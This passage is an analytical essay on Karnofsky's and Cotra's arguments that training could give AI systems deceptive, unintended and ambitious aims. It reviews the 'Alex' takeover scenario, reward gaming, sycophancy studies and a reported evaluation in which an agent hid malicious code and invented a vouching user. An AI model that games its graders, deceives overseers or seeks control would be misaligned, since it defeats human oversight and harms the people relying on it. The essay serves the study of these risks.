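# Karnofsky's "Why Would AI 'Aim' To Defeat Humanity?": the argument that training could give AI unintended aims

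## What Karnofsky claimed, and the "Alex" scenario behind it

Holden Karnofsky published *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* on his blog, Cold Takes, in November 2022. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In the essay, he argues that if companies build very powerful AI systems with roughly the methods they already use, and take no specific precautions, those systems will probably end up working to take control of the world away from humans, even if nobody intends it. He attributes this to training, in which developers reward whatever looks like good behavior to them, and the resulting systems may pursue something other than what the developers had in mind.

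Karnofsky uses "defeating humanity" to mean AIs gaining enough control that they, instead of humans, determine what happens in the world. That could involve killing people or just containing them so that they can't interfere.

Karnofsky explains in a footnote that by "likely" he means a more than 50/50 chance of disaster. That probability is conditional on a list of assumptions, and he doesn't multiply it by the chance that they hold, so anyone who quotes him as giving humanity worse than even odds has misread him. He concedes that "there's an awful lot going on in those assumptions". But he argues that a reader who grants them need only accept that the AI systems could defeat humanity and that their aims would be both ambitious and unintended.

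An earlier Cold Takes post had argued that AI could defeat humanity. The November essay discusses why AI might aim to do so, and later posts in the series cover the difficulty of safety research and possible remedies.

### What "aim" means

Karnofsky prefers "aim" to "goal" or "motivation" because he doesn't want readers to picture resentful machines with evil grins. He says an AI aims for a state of the world when it makes calculations, choices and plans selected to reach that state. By this definition, an AI can have aims without having feelings or consciousness.

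The chess computer Deep Blue has a set of possible moves, calculates where each might lead, and favors those that fit into a plan for checkmating its opponent. In this sense it aims for checkmate, though it doesn't desire checkmate the way a person desires food.

Karnofsky then imagines an AI assistant that can use a web browser and make limited payments from someone's bank account. The user asks for a great TV at a great price. The assistant's "moves" are now browser commands, and there are far more of them than in chess. It could email or phone a seller, and it could deceive the seller to get a discount. It could also write and run code, including code that exploits a security hole. At this stage, Karnofsky claims only that such moves could serve the aim and require no malice, not that an assistant would make them. He adds that it may be more accurate to say the assistant aims for a high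 satisfaction score from its user than for a good TV, a distinction that matters later.

The chess example explains the word "aim" well but is less helpful for understanding where aims come from. Deep Blue's engineers wrote its objective into the program, but nobody does that with a trained neural network. Most of Karnofsky's argument is about the aims that training might produce instead.

### Karnofsky's five assumptions

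One of the essay's five assumptions is that the coming decades will bring AI able to automate essentially all the human activities that drive science and technology. Karnofsky defended this at length in an earlier series, where he put the chance above 50% for this century and above 10% for about the next 15 years.

He also assumes that such AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He calls this way of reasoning "nearcasting" and compares it to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up.

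Karnofsky assumes the AI is trained by trial and error. The system tries something, at first almost at random, and gets information about how well it did. The training process then adjusts it to do more of what worked. Human judges may provide much of the feedback, especially for fuzzy tasks such as producing helpful scientific insights. After enough tries the system is good at the task, but its developers mostly can't look inside to see how it works.

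Karnofsky also assumes that developers take no specific countermeasures against the danger he describes. He does so to see what would happen by default, and says that later posts will relax this assumption.

He gives the most space to the last assumption, "ambition", which is that people keep pushing their systems to be more autonomous, more creative and more effective in new situations. In his example, one team uses AI to build a wildly successful snack company, and another pushes its own AI to build a more aggressive competitor. He thinks this pressure favors systems that figure out whatever it takes to reach an outcome over systems that repeat a fixed procedure. Without this pressure, there would be much less reason to describe the systems as having aims.

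### Alex

Karnofsky does not claim the argument is original. He says his most direct inspiration was a long July 2022 post by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. "Transformative AI" is her term for AI that sets off an explosion in scientific and technological research. Cotra makes her case through a story about a fictional company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex.

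Cotra states three assumptions of her own. Under "racing forward", companies try to train the most powerful models they can and don't stop before those models could defeat humanity. Under "HFDT scales far", larger models and harder tasks are enough for human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) to produce AI that advances frontier science by itself. In this training method, one model learns many hard tasks at once through reinforcement learning on human ratings and other measures of performance. Under "naive safety effort", companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

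Magma starts by training Alex to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. Reinforcement learning follows. Alex works through episodes, each a long string of observations and actions, and training pushes it to maximize the discounted sum of rewards up to the end of the current episode. In standard notation, at step $t$ of an episode that ends at step $T$, that sum is

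$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The tasks range from mathematical puzzles and strategy games to software, factual questions and business advice. Magma wants Alex to cope with problems it has never seen, so it chooses tasks that call for long-range planning and unusual solutions.

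Magma also wants Alex to be safe. Its evaluators give low rewards for lying, cheating and illegal suggestions. When researchers find a bad behavior, they change the training data or the ratings, retrain Alex, and test it with new chances to misbehave in the same way. Cotra expects this to work well enough that eventually no test the researchers can set up shows Alex acting deceitfully or harmfully.

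By then Alex has a high degree of *situational awareness*. It can reason about being a machine learning model, how Magma trains it, and the psychology of the people who rate it. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could state that it was a language model but made little consistent use of the fact. Cotra compares Alex with a college student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the grading. She thinks Alex needs no brilliant insight to reach this awareness, because it receives human feedback constantly, can read about machine learning, and must understand the whole training process to do AI research, one of the most lucrative things Magma wants from it.

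Human raters make systematic mistakes, so in some episodes a misleading answer earns more reward than an honest one. A model that recognizes and exploits those episodes will outscore one that is always straightforward. Training therefore favors what Cotra calls *playing the training game*, which means looking as good as possible to Magma while knowingly going against its intent whenever that earns more reward. In the lab this does little damage, on the order of white lies and flattering emphasis. Cotra worries that Magma has trained Alex to follow some strategy other than honesty and obedience, and can't tell from Alex's behavior which one.

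Magma then deploys perhaps hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to do research and development. The copies improve chips, software and AI methods and earn money to buy more hardware, which allows more and better copies. Cotra compares Magma's staff to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of history up to 2022. The staff still send rewards, but increasingly based on crude signals, such as whether profits are rising.

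Cotra gives two reasons why a takeover eventually becomes the better strategy for Alex. If Alex still maximizes reward as it did in the lab, it does best by seizing whatever determines reward: the datacenter that records the numbers, the people who enter them, or everything those people can see. If Alex has instead acquired an odd mixture of other motives, freedom from human control serves most of those too. If Magma catches and punishes a failed attempt, Alex may learn to wait for a better opportunity.

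Cotra calls the Alex scenario very unlikely in its exact form. In 2022 she expected slower progress, more specialized models and no clear line between lab and deployment. She thinks the argument mostly holds even with those changes. The most important possible exception she names is a world that already has many models nearly as capable as Alex, since they might help supervise it.

### How the two texts differ

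Cotra's and Karnofsky's pieces aren't independent evidence, because an error in their shared reasoning would affect both. Cotra thanks Karnofsky as her manager and says he will write the follow-ups. Karnofsky says he is largely presenting the same ideas in a more accessible form.

Karnofsky's popular version, the Cold Takes essay, never mentions Alex, although he used parts of Cotra's scenario elsewhere. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed very soon*, a coauthored reply to his separate nearcasting series, describes that series as built on Cotra's Magma and HFDT. Cotra treats situational awareness as a distinct step with its own evidence, but the essay leaves it mostly implicit and assumes an AI advanced enough to reason about its judges' psychology. Cotra also works through what reward would favor in the lab and then after deployment, while Karnofsky relies more on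 an analogy with human evolution, which she mentions only briefly.

Karnofsky also assumes that nobody specifically tries to prevent the problem, whereas Cotra assumes that Magma has a substantial everyday safety program and argues that it would still fail to prevent a takeover. Her claim is harder to defend, but more useful for judging real companies.

Her claim is conditional too, at "more likely than not" given the three assumptions. In the comments under the post she gave her overall probability of doom from AI as "something like 25%". The two figures fit together. Write $A$ for the three assumptions jointly, and count a takeover as doom:

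$$P(\text{doom}) \ge P(\text{takeover} \mid A) \times P(A)$$

With 0.25 on the left side and a conditional probability above 0.5, $P(A)$ must be below 0.5. If Cotra put the conditional probability at 0.8, $P(A)$ could be at most about 0.31. So she thought it more likely than not that at least one of her assumptions would fail, and she says outright that she adopted "racing forward" and "naive safety effort" for reasons other than believing them.

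### Relaxing the assumption of no countermeasures

Karnofsky dropped his own version of that assumption within weeks, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (December 2022). He borrows another of Cotra's illustrations, in which an eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, knowing that some applicants are manipulative. He sees three broad ways the child might succeed.

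One approach is what Karnofsky calls "digital neuroscience", research that decodes what goes on inside a neural network, so that developers could check directly for deception or strange aims. He expected at least basic success if transformative AI was several decades off, and put the odds of that at about 50/50 if it was less than a decade off.

Another is to limit the AI. Training a system to write the code that a particular human would write leaves much less room for ambitious aims than training it to write whatever code achieves some goal. Developers might also build systems that plan only over the next few hours, or that know nothing about human psychology. Karnofsky guessed that unlimited systems would eventually be more powerful, so this hope depends on how long developers refrain from building them.

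The remaining hope is to have AIs check one another. An AI rewarded for exposing misleading answers has different incentives from the AI that gave them. This could fail if the AIs coordinate against their overseers, or if their disputes become too hard for humans to judge.

Karnofsky thought all of these looked better in a world that was cautious about AI than in one racing to build it, and he chose not to weigh them against each other to reach an overall judgment. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover under 10% or over 90%.

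### The assumptions in 2026

Karnofsky disclosed in the 2022 essay that his wife was the president and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He joined the company full-time in January 2025, and the Berkman Klein Center's profile lists him as a Member of Technical Staff working on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host put the family's stake at tens and conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry about bias legitimate and said people shouldn't simply trust him. This is a reason to discount his later optimism somewhat, though he also said in the interview that humanity was handling AI about as badly as it could.

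The assumption that very powerful AI will arrive soon, in a recognizable world, looks stronger than it did in 2022. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post, Karnofsky reported that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing two of the company's high capability thresholds within two years, including one for AI that does AI research.

Trial-and-error training is still the standard approach, but the "ambition" assumption has proved less accurate. In 2022 Karnofsky expected companies to give an AI an open-ended job, such as making money, leave it alone for a long time, and reward the result. By July 2025, he told 80,000 Hours, he thought he had "overly priced in" that picture. Companies prefer the shortest and most easily checked tasks that will do, and such tasks had taken them further than he expected. A model trained on them may well learn to fake success,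 but it gets little practice in accumulating resources and power over a long period. This matters for his 2022 argument because he still finds open-ended training the most persuasive reason to expect power-seeking. He expected tasks to get longer and thought there was a high chance that companies would eventually train in the more dangerous, open-ended way, though in his view they might have automated AI researchers working on safety before then.

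Cotra's "racing forward" was a simplification, but it now describes the industry rather well. Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped the earlier structure under which the company would pause if its safeguards fell short. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company's main justification was a collective action problem: if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, presents the revision mainly as a way to fix design flaws. He doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, because he thinks many developers don't want to slow down whatever the others do. Under the LessWrong version of his post, one commenter called the change a broken promise that people had relied on in making career decisions, and another recalled Anthropic employees saying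 more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. On either account, Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about this risk, does not plan to stop by itself.

The assumption of "no countermeasures" no longer holds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, its ninth version since September 2023, and the projects Karnofsky described in 2025 include deliberately training deceptive models to learn how to detect them. But the clearest successes he credits to the policy concern people who would misuse or steal a model. He says it drove Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and to improve its information security, with more mixed results. These measures protect much less against a model whose own aims have gone wrong, which is the danger both 2022 texts describe.

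Karnofsky now sounds more optimistic that countermeasures will suffice. He told 80,000 Hours that things would probably end well even if humanity did a horrible job, which sounds like a reversal of his "more than 50/50" odds of disaster. Part of the difference is that his 2025 scenario allows for relatively simple safety measures, and for a period in which roughly human-level AIs do large amounts of safety research before anything far more capable exists. The rest comes from his doubt that current training produces power-seeking in the first place. He did not extend this optimism to company promises, and wrote in his February 2026 post that neither the old policy nor the new one could keep the risks low on a voluntary basis.

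## How mistaken ratings could train an AI to deceive

Karnofsky's argument for unintended aims starts with deception. In the Cold Takes essay he imagines training an AI by asking it questions. If an answer strikes him as honest, accurate and helpful, he reinforces it, and otherwise he discourages it. (He notes that real developers would more likely train a second model to imitate his judgments and let it do the grading, but he thinks the dynamics are the same.)

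Karnofsky will eventually ask the AI about something he is wrong about. For example, one of his earlier posts argued that gender relations before agriculture seem to have been bad. Suppose that post was mistaken, and better research would have found a high degree of equality between the sexes. The AI says so, with strong evidence, but Karnofsky feels defensive and marks the answer as bad. The AI tries again, says that gender relations were bad, and gets a good mark. He has unintentionally discouraged an honest answer and reinforced one that he already agreed with.

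A single mistaken rating matters little, but the AI is learning a general rule for earning good ratings. Karnofsky compares two such rules. The intended rule is to answer honestly, accurately and helpfully. The unintended rule is to understand the judge and give whatever answer the judge will think is correct. The two rules produce the same answers when the judge is right, but the unintended rule scores higher when the judge is wrong, so training favors it in the long run even if mistakes are rare. He thinks the same holds for an AI that carries out plans, since a plan that only makes the judge believe the job went well can earn the same rating as one that succeeds.

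For this argument to work, the AI must also be able to tell where the judge is wrong, and training must find the higher-scoring rule even when that rule is complicated. Karnofsky doesn't argue for either premise at length. Both rest on his assumption that the AI is very advanced.

The premise that judges make mistakes is much more likely to be true. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training an AI in the 1400s. If the AI worked out that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding or softening the discovery. The Church's graders wouldn't have realized their ratings were mistaken, and Cotra would be very surprised if modern AI developers had no similar blind spots.

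### A worked example, with audits

Neither Karnofsky nor Cotra gives numbers for the argument, so these are invented for illustration. An approved answer scores 1 and a rejected answer scores 0. The judge is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions. An AI that always answers honestly then scores 950, and one that follows the unintended rule scores 1,000.

The figure of 1,000 assumes that the AI predicts perfectly what the judge believes. If it gives false answers to questions where the judge knew the truth, it loses a point each time, and with more than 50 of these errors, honesty would score higher. A model with a poor understanding of its judge would therefore score higher by being honest.

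Karnofsky considers auditing the answers, with a panel of other people taking a closer look at one question in every 100. Suppose the audits fall at random and the panel always catches the judge's error. It gives an honest answer its point after all, and it fines a deceptive answer $P$ points in place of the point it would have earned. On a question that the judge has wrong, deception pays only if

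$$0.99 - 0.01P > 0.01, \quad \text{that is, if } P < 98.$$

A 100-point penalty is enough to make honesty the better policy, even though audits miss 99 of every 100 lies. Audits therefore work better here than Karnofsky's brief discussion of them suggests.

But this depends on the panel being right. Suppose the panel shares the judge's mistake on 10 of the 50 questions, and the AI knows which ones. It can tell the truth on the other 40 and deceive on those 10 without risk. The panel will also mistake an honest answer to one of those 10 for a deceptive one and fine it. With a fine of 100 points, this lowers an honest AI's score by an average of one more point on each of those questions, so an AI that deceives selectively finishes about 20 points ahead. Karnofsky's objection to audits is that they train the AI in this way to give answers that look good to the panel. He concludes that the problem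 is deep and has no easy countermeasure, but says he is only asserting this and refers readers to Cotra for the details.

### Models trained on human approval

Karnofsky cites an old robotics experiment as evidence. Researchers wanted a simulated robot to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its empty hand in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a successful grasp. The training rewarded apparent success, as he describes. But the robot could find this trick by chance, without understanding its judges, so we can't learn much from the experiment about the unintended rule in its full form.

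Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, seemed to supply a closer example. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, usually through a second model that has learned to predict those ratings. They used RLHF to train one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. After the training, approval rates rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and 14 points for programs, but the models were correct hardly more often. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For programs it rose by 18.3 points. The trained models had learned to invent supporting evidence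 and to write code that was harder to read.

However, the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the automated grader never saw the stories. The training code also cut the stories so short for the model that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they restored the full text for both and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the gaming of the grader disappeared. They had the resources to test only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. The missing text can't fully explain the gaming, because when they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, the gaming did not return, though accuracy stayed close to chance.

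This makes the 2024 result weak evidence about ordinary training, although Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The flawed setup does show that a grader with no way to check the facts rewards answers for sounding persuasive. Karnofsky worries about future questions on which people would be in roughly the same position as that grader.

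A commercial product offers a case without this flaw. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not measure the effect of the thumbs data alone.

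Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the other results were good. The trial users were in effect checking the model with the same weakness as the original judges. But the episode also shows a limit of the argument as applied to 2025 models. OpenAI could see the problem within two days and began a full rollback on April 28. Flattery on this scale is easy to notice, and a model can flatter without knowing that what it says is false.

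### Would training settle on honesty anyway?

Karnofsky raises the objection that an AI would have little reason to learn a complicated rule about manipulating people if a simple rule about telling the truth scored almost as well. He gives two replies. First, "telling the truth" isn't simple when questions are open-ended and involve values. Developers hope for something like "behave as a human would want if the human understood everything you can see", which could easily be more complex than "do whatever the human rewards". Second, for a capable enough system, the extra score is worth the extra complexity. People who want good ratings from a supervisor tend to work out how the supervisor judges them, and he expects AI to do the same.

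The first reply is convincing for questions about ancient gender relations but much less so for ordinary factual ones, where saying what you believe looks simpler than modeling someone else's beliefs. Cotra concedes that honesty's simplicity might decide the matter if honesty earned almost as much reward, but she expects the difference in reward to be too large for that. They disagree about the size of that difference, and neither of them estimated it.

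Another objection comes from a commenter on Cotra's post, apparently Ivan Vendrov. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in many small steps. The commenter argued that this search follows a nearly continuous path instead of jumping to the highest-scoring program, and that the model's capabilities should also grow continuously. If so, its first attempts at deception should be clumsy and get caught, and it might settle on honesty before it becomes a good liar.

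Adam Jermyn replied that a continuous change can still be extremely steep, especially in models with memory, which do much of their learning between training updates. Vendrov said he wouldn't stake humanity's future on his assumption, but he still found it unlikely that one step would make a model much more capable. A commenter called dsj described how the argument could fail even if Vendrov was right about that. The AI gets steadily better at predicting people but keeps deciding that a lie would be too risky. Once it judges that a lie is likely enough to work, it lies and succeeds on its first try, so its behavior changes suddenly even though its capabilities grew smoothly. As dsj pointed out, this scenario requires an AI that is trying to get reward, which is a separate question.

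Some recent mathematics helps here. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. They start from a standard result about the policy that RLHF would ideally reach:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this training, $r$ is the learned reward, and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes toward reward. As a simplification, suppose every answer endorsing the false belief gets $\Delta$ more reward than every answer correcting it. Training then multiplies the odds of an endorsement by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. If the model used to endorse false beliefs 1% of the time, it will endorse them 2.7% of the time when $\beta\Delta = 1$, and 60% of the time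 when $\beta\Delta = 5$.

A behavior that the model almost never shows grows slowly at first, and Shapira and colleagues find that the effect nearly vanishes when a model is confident in its knowledge regardless of what the user believes. This gives some support to the hope that an honest model will stay honest. But under strong enough pressure, a rare behavior becomes common without any sudden jump in ability. The formula describes only the end point of ideal training, so it can't show whether real training would get stuck at honesty along the way.

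They trace the bias to raters who favor answers that agree with their own views. In their experiments, rewards that favored agreement were common and made behavior drift in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, calculated to stop sycophancy from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible. This looks useful, but developers can write such a correction only for a bias they already know about.

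### Closing the gap with better grading

Another commenter on Cotra's post suggested that a clever reward scheme might let an honest AI score close to the best possible score. Cotra agreed that this didn't look impossible. Developers could stick to questions people are confident about, give the judges AI assistants, or ask several versions of the AI the same question and compare the answers. She expected such efforts to narrow the gap between an honest AI's score and the best possible one, but not quite close it. She thought that other methods, such as tools for inspecting a model's internals, might then be enough to make honesty the favored outcome.

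Cotra also considers several simpler precautions that a company like Magma might try. It could have well-informed people grade how the AI talks to badly informed ones, and reward it for telling a flat-earther that the Earth is round. She thinks this would work up to a point, but the AI can act as if the best-informed grader the company can hire were always watching. The company could also require the AI to prove its claims. Cotra expects that to work well in mathematics and physics, where good arguments are easy to check, but badly in policy or economics, where checking them is harder. If the company goes back and lowers the reward for lies it discovers later, the AI learns to avoid the lies that people are likely to discover.

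In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of a better grader. In their tasks, a model reads descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must give a rule that explains which is which, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A simple automatic checker tests only whether the output labels every train correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name without finding a rule. The stricter checker renames the trains first, so a list fails but a real rule still works.

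The researchers trained two identical models, one graded by a simple checker and the other by a strict one. The model with the simple checker began using shortcuts partway through training and relied on them increasingly. The model with the strict checker almost never used them. Better grading can therefore remove the problem almost completely, at least when researchers know exactly which loophole to close, but Karnofsky's argument is about loopholes that nobody has noticed.

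Helff and colleagues also tested models that companies had already released. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini took 0 shortcuts on its lowest reasoning setting, 32 on the middle one and 84 on the highest. That fits Karnofsky's expectation that more capable systems will find more ways to satisfy a grader. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a logical rule, which makes the shortcut harder for a reader to spot. Still, these results come from one kind of puzzle, and the grader was a program with no beliefs to manipulate.

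*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text-based games where researchers could confirm whether a model had cheated. Telling the models to respect the rules reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder, and models that could remember earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started.

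### Deception that pays even when ratings are accurate

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, has a different worry that would remain even if the ratings were perfect. He describes it in MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, a reply to a draft of Karnofsky's next essay, on the difficulty of measuring AI safety. He argues that when an AI could achieve something better by deceiving its operators, this is a fact about the world, not a flaw in the AI. That leaves three options: change the world so that deception doesn't help, keep the AI from noticing that it helps, or keep the AI from acting on what it has noticed.

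He thinks the first would require solving the whole alignment problem. He compares the second to keeping an AI from learning that the Earth is round. This is easy while the AI is weak, but as it improves, it learns trigonometry and how shadows work, and eventually combines them to work out the Earth's shape. Developers can't train trigonometry away without ruining the AI's usefulness. Training gradually might not give them a warning either, because the separate skills may grow gradually while the forbidden belief does not. He writes, "The smoothness doesn't have to occur along the most convenient dimension." He expects the third option to fail similarly, because an AI that has learned to avoid one form of deception will later find the same advantage in a form that its training didn't cover.

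Soares admits that he hasn't defended this last comparison, between noticing truths and exploiting advantages, in much detail. Many people know that a lie would benefit them and still don't tell it. His argument also assumes that the AI has a goal that honesty would hinder. Karnofsky considered the issues from their discussion mostly separate from his point. Accurate ratings would answer Karnofsky's argument, but they would answer Soares's only if they also gave the AI aims that deception doesn't serve.

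Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher behind RLHF, returned to the problem of ratings in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he put at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the concern behind this in terms close to Karnofsky's: training gives models an incentive to get a high score instead of teaching them to help people, and they are learning to game the grading. Cotra names Christiano as the person who most influenced her views on alignment, so this isn't independent confirmation of the 2022 argument.

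Christiano's main example was a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done and invented a user to vouch for the code. This looks more like Soares's problem than Karnofsky's, because the maintainer was an obstacle to the task and wasn't rating the agent's answers, so he had no ratings to make more accurate. Training may have rewarded similar behavior earlier, but Field gives no evidence either way.

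Christiano thinks that fixing the ways models game their rewards, and building better graders, will help for the next few generations of models (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under control.

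## Why the aims that result might not be the intended ones

An AI can deceive its judges without having an aim that its developers would object to. An employee who exaggerates in every performance review may still want the company to do well. Mistaken ratings could similarly teach an AI to distort the truth when that helps it, without giving it any reason to seek control of the world. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky notes that the argument from ratings leaves open which states of the world the AI would plan to reach, so he argues separately that they probably wouldn't be the ones humans had in mind.

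### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky argues that good behavior in training reveals very little about what a capable AI is aiming for. If an AI that aims to produce as many paperclips as possible understands its situation, it can work out that its best move for now is to look useful and safe. It will then get the same ratings as an AI that really aims to be useful and safe. The same is true of an AI that aims for power, or for almost anything else ambitious. He notes exceptions in a footnote, such as an AI that aims to gain power for itself but counts the version of itself running ten minutes from now as a different system. That AI would gain nothing by behaving well today.

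Ratings therefore can't rule out a dangerous aim. Karnofsky gives two reasons to think one is likely. The intended aim is probably complicated, something like helping people develop new technologies without causing problems A, B or C. Training also works against the intended aim whenever a judge mistakenly punishes behavior that served it.

The point about complexity is weaker than it looks. Elsewhere in the essay, Karnofsky says he is asking only for powerful systems that don't aim to bring down civilization, not for AI that shares all human values. Many aims would meet that standard, and some of them may be fairly simple.

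Karnofsky thinks it is extremely hard to know what an AI would end up aiming for, but he offers two candidates. One is power and resources, which help with so many tasks that an AI that habitually pursued them might consistently earn better ratings. The other is "digital representations of human approval", because some record of approval exists every time the AI gets positive reinforcement. He expects an AI to have a mixture of aims, as humans do. He also thinks an AI could outwit humanity without having a sensible aim, since plenty of intelligent people devote themselves to fame or sex.

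### The comparison with evolution

Karnofsky's main illustration is human evolution, arguably the only precedent for minds this capable arising through something like trial and error. Natural selection "reinforced" reproductive success by making more people like those who had it. Yet humans aim for power, status and pleasure rather than for as many descendants as possible, and they invented birth control. Someone who knew only what natural selection reinforced might not have expected this. Rewarding an AI for producing valuable technologies might likewise give it an aim that only coincided with producing them during training.

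He concedes in a footnote that the analogy "has a lot of problems", because AI developers have many tools that natural selection lacked. Paul Christiano had made this point a few months earlier in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings of AI catastrophe. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because developers can shape training deliberately. He expected that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have those traits at today's levels of human ability, and that the breeding might stop working only at levels far beyond today's.

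But breeders select for what they can see, so mistaken ratings are still a problem. Christiano has doubts about the analogy, but his Hinton Lectures showed that he isn't confident about the outcome either.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, criticized the analogy on other grounds in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that genes set up a brain and some crude reward circuits but not values, which a person learns over a lifetime that evolution doesn't supervise. AI training, by contrast, directly and repeatedly adjusts the network that does the learning. Pope thinks it is better compared to one person learning from experience. People who like ice cream have usually eaten it and found it rewarding, and he concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. Karnofsky could accept that conclusion and still say that a developer with false beliefs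 will reward some bad actions without noticing.

Evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce minds that aim for another, but not how often AI training would do so. It also fits badly with one of Karnofsky's candidate aims, the AI's own reward. Reproductive success played the role in evolution that reward plays in AI training, and humans mostly did not come to aim for it. If evolution is a guide, we should expect AI systems to aim for something other than their own reward.

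### Does training on reward make a model value reward?

Cotra gives reward a larger role. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, she writes that the training of Alex, a hypothetical AI model, "pushes it to maximize its expected reward", and that Alex will therefore deceive its evaluators when doing so would increase its reward.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, challenged this reasoning. His general argument is in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He points out that reward is a number the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations came before it. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts trash in a bin. Training might strengthen a tendency to pick up nearby trash. The robot can learn this without a concept of reward, and if it never tampers with the reward counter during training, training never strengthens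 tampering. Similarly, many people know that a drug would feel wonderful and still don't take it.

Cotra answered that her claim was about which behavior training selects, not what the model values. Training strengthens whatever produces the rewarded deception, whether or not that is a desire for reward.

Turner's point means that an AI trained on reward won't necessarily aim for reward. This weakens Cotra's most specific prediction, in which Alex seizes the datacenter that records its rewards, and makes "digital representations of human approval" one guess among many about what an AI would aim for. But the resulting aims could still be unintended. For example, a robot that learned to grab nearby trash may also grab nearby things that aren't trash.

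Cotra's answer works well for the lab, where ratings keep shaping Alex's behavior. After deployment, Alex has options it never had in training, and what it does depends on what it values. A claim about which behavior training selected doesn't establish what those values are. Cotra's fallback argument is that a takeover would serve most other motives too. This assumes that those motives are ambitious, and it relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for almost any ambitious aim.

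### The dispute over "malign priors"

In the main exchange under Karnofsky's post, a commenter wrote that the argument silently assumes "malign priors". A prior here is a training method's tendency to find some behaviors or goals more readily than others that score equally well. The commenter argued that mistaken ratings alone are not enough to give an AI dangerous goals, because training must also be reasonably likely to arrive at such goals.

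The formula for ideal RLHF that Shapira and colleagues used helps to show what is at stake, if we stretch it from single answers to whole patterns of behavior. Let $p_U$ and $p_I$ be the prior probabilities of an unintended and an intended pattern, and let $\Delta$ now be the extra reward that the unintended one earns, with $\beta$ as before. After training, the odds are

$$\frac{P(U)}{P(I)} = \frac{p_U}{p_I}\, e^{\beta\Delta}$$

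When a paperclip-aiming AI behaves exactly like a well-meaning one in training, $\Delta$ is zero and the prior alone determines which pattern is likelier. Mistaken ratings make $\Delta$ positive, but if the prior favors the intended pattern by a million to one, the unintended pattern becomes likelier only when $\beta\Delta$ exceeds about 13.8.

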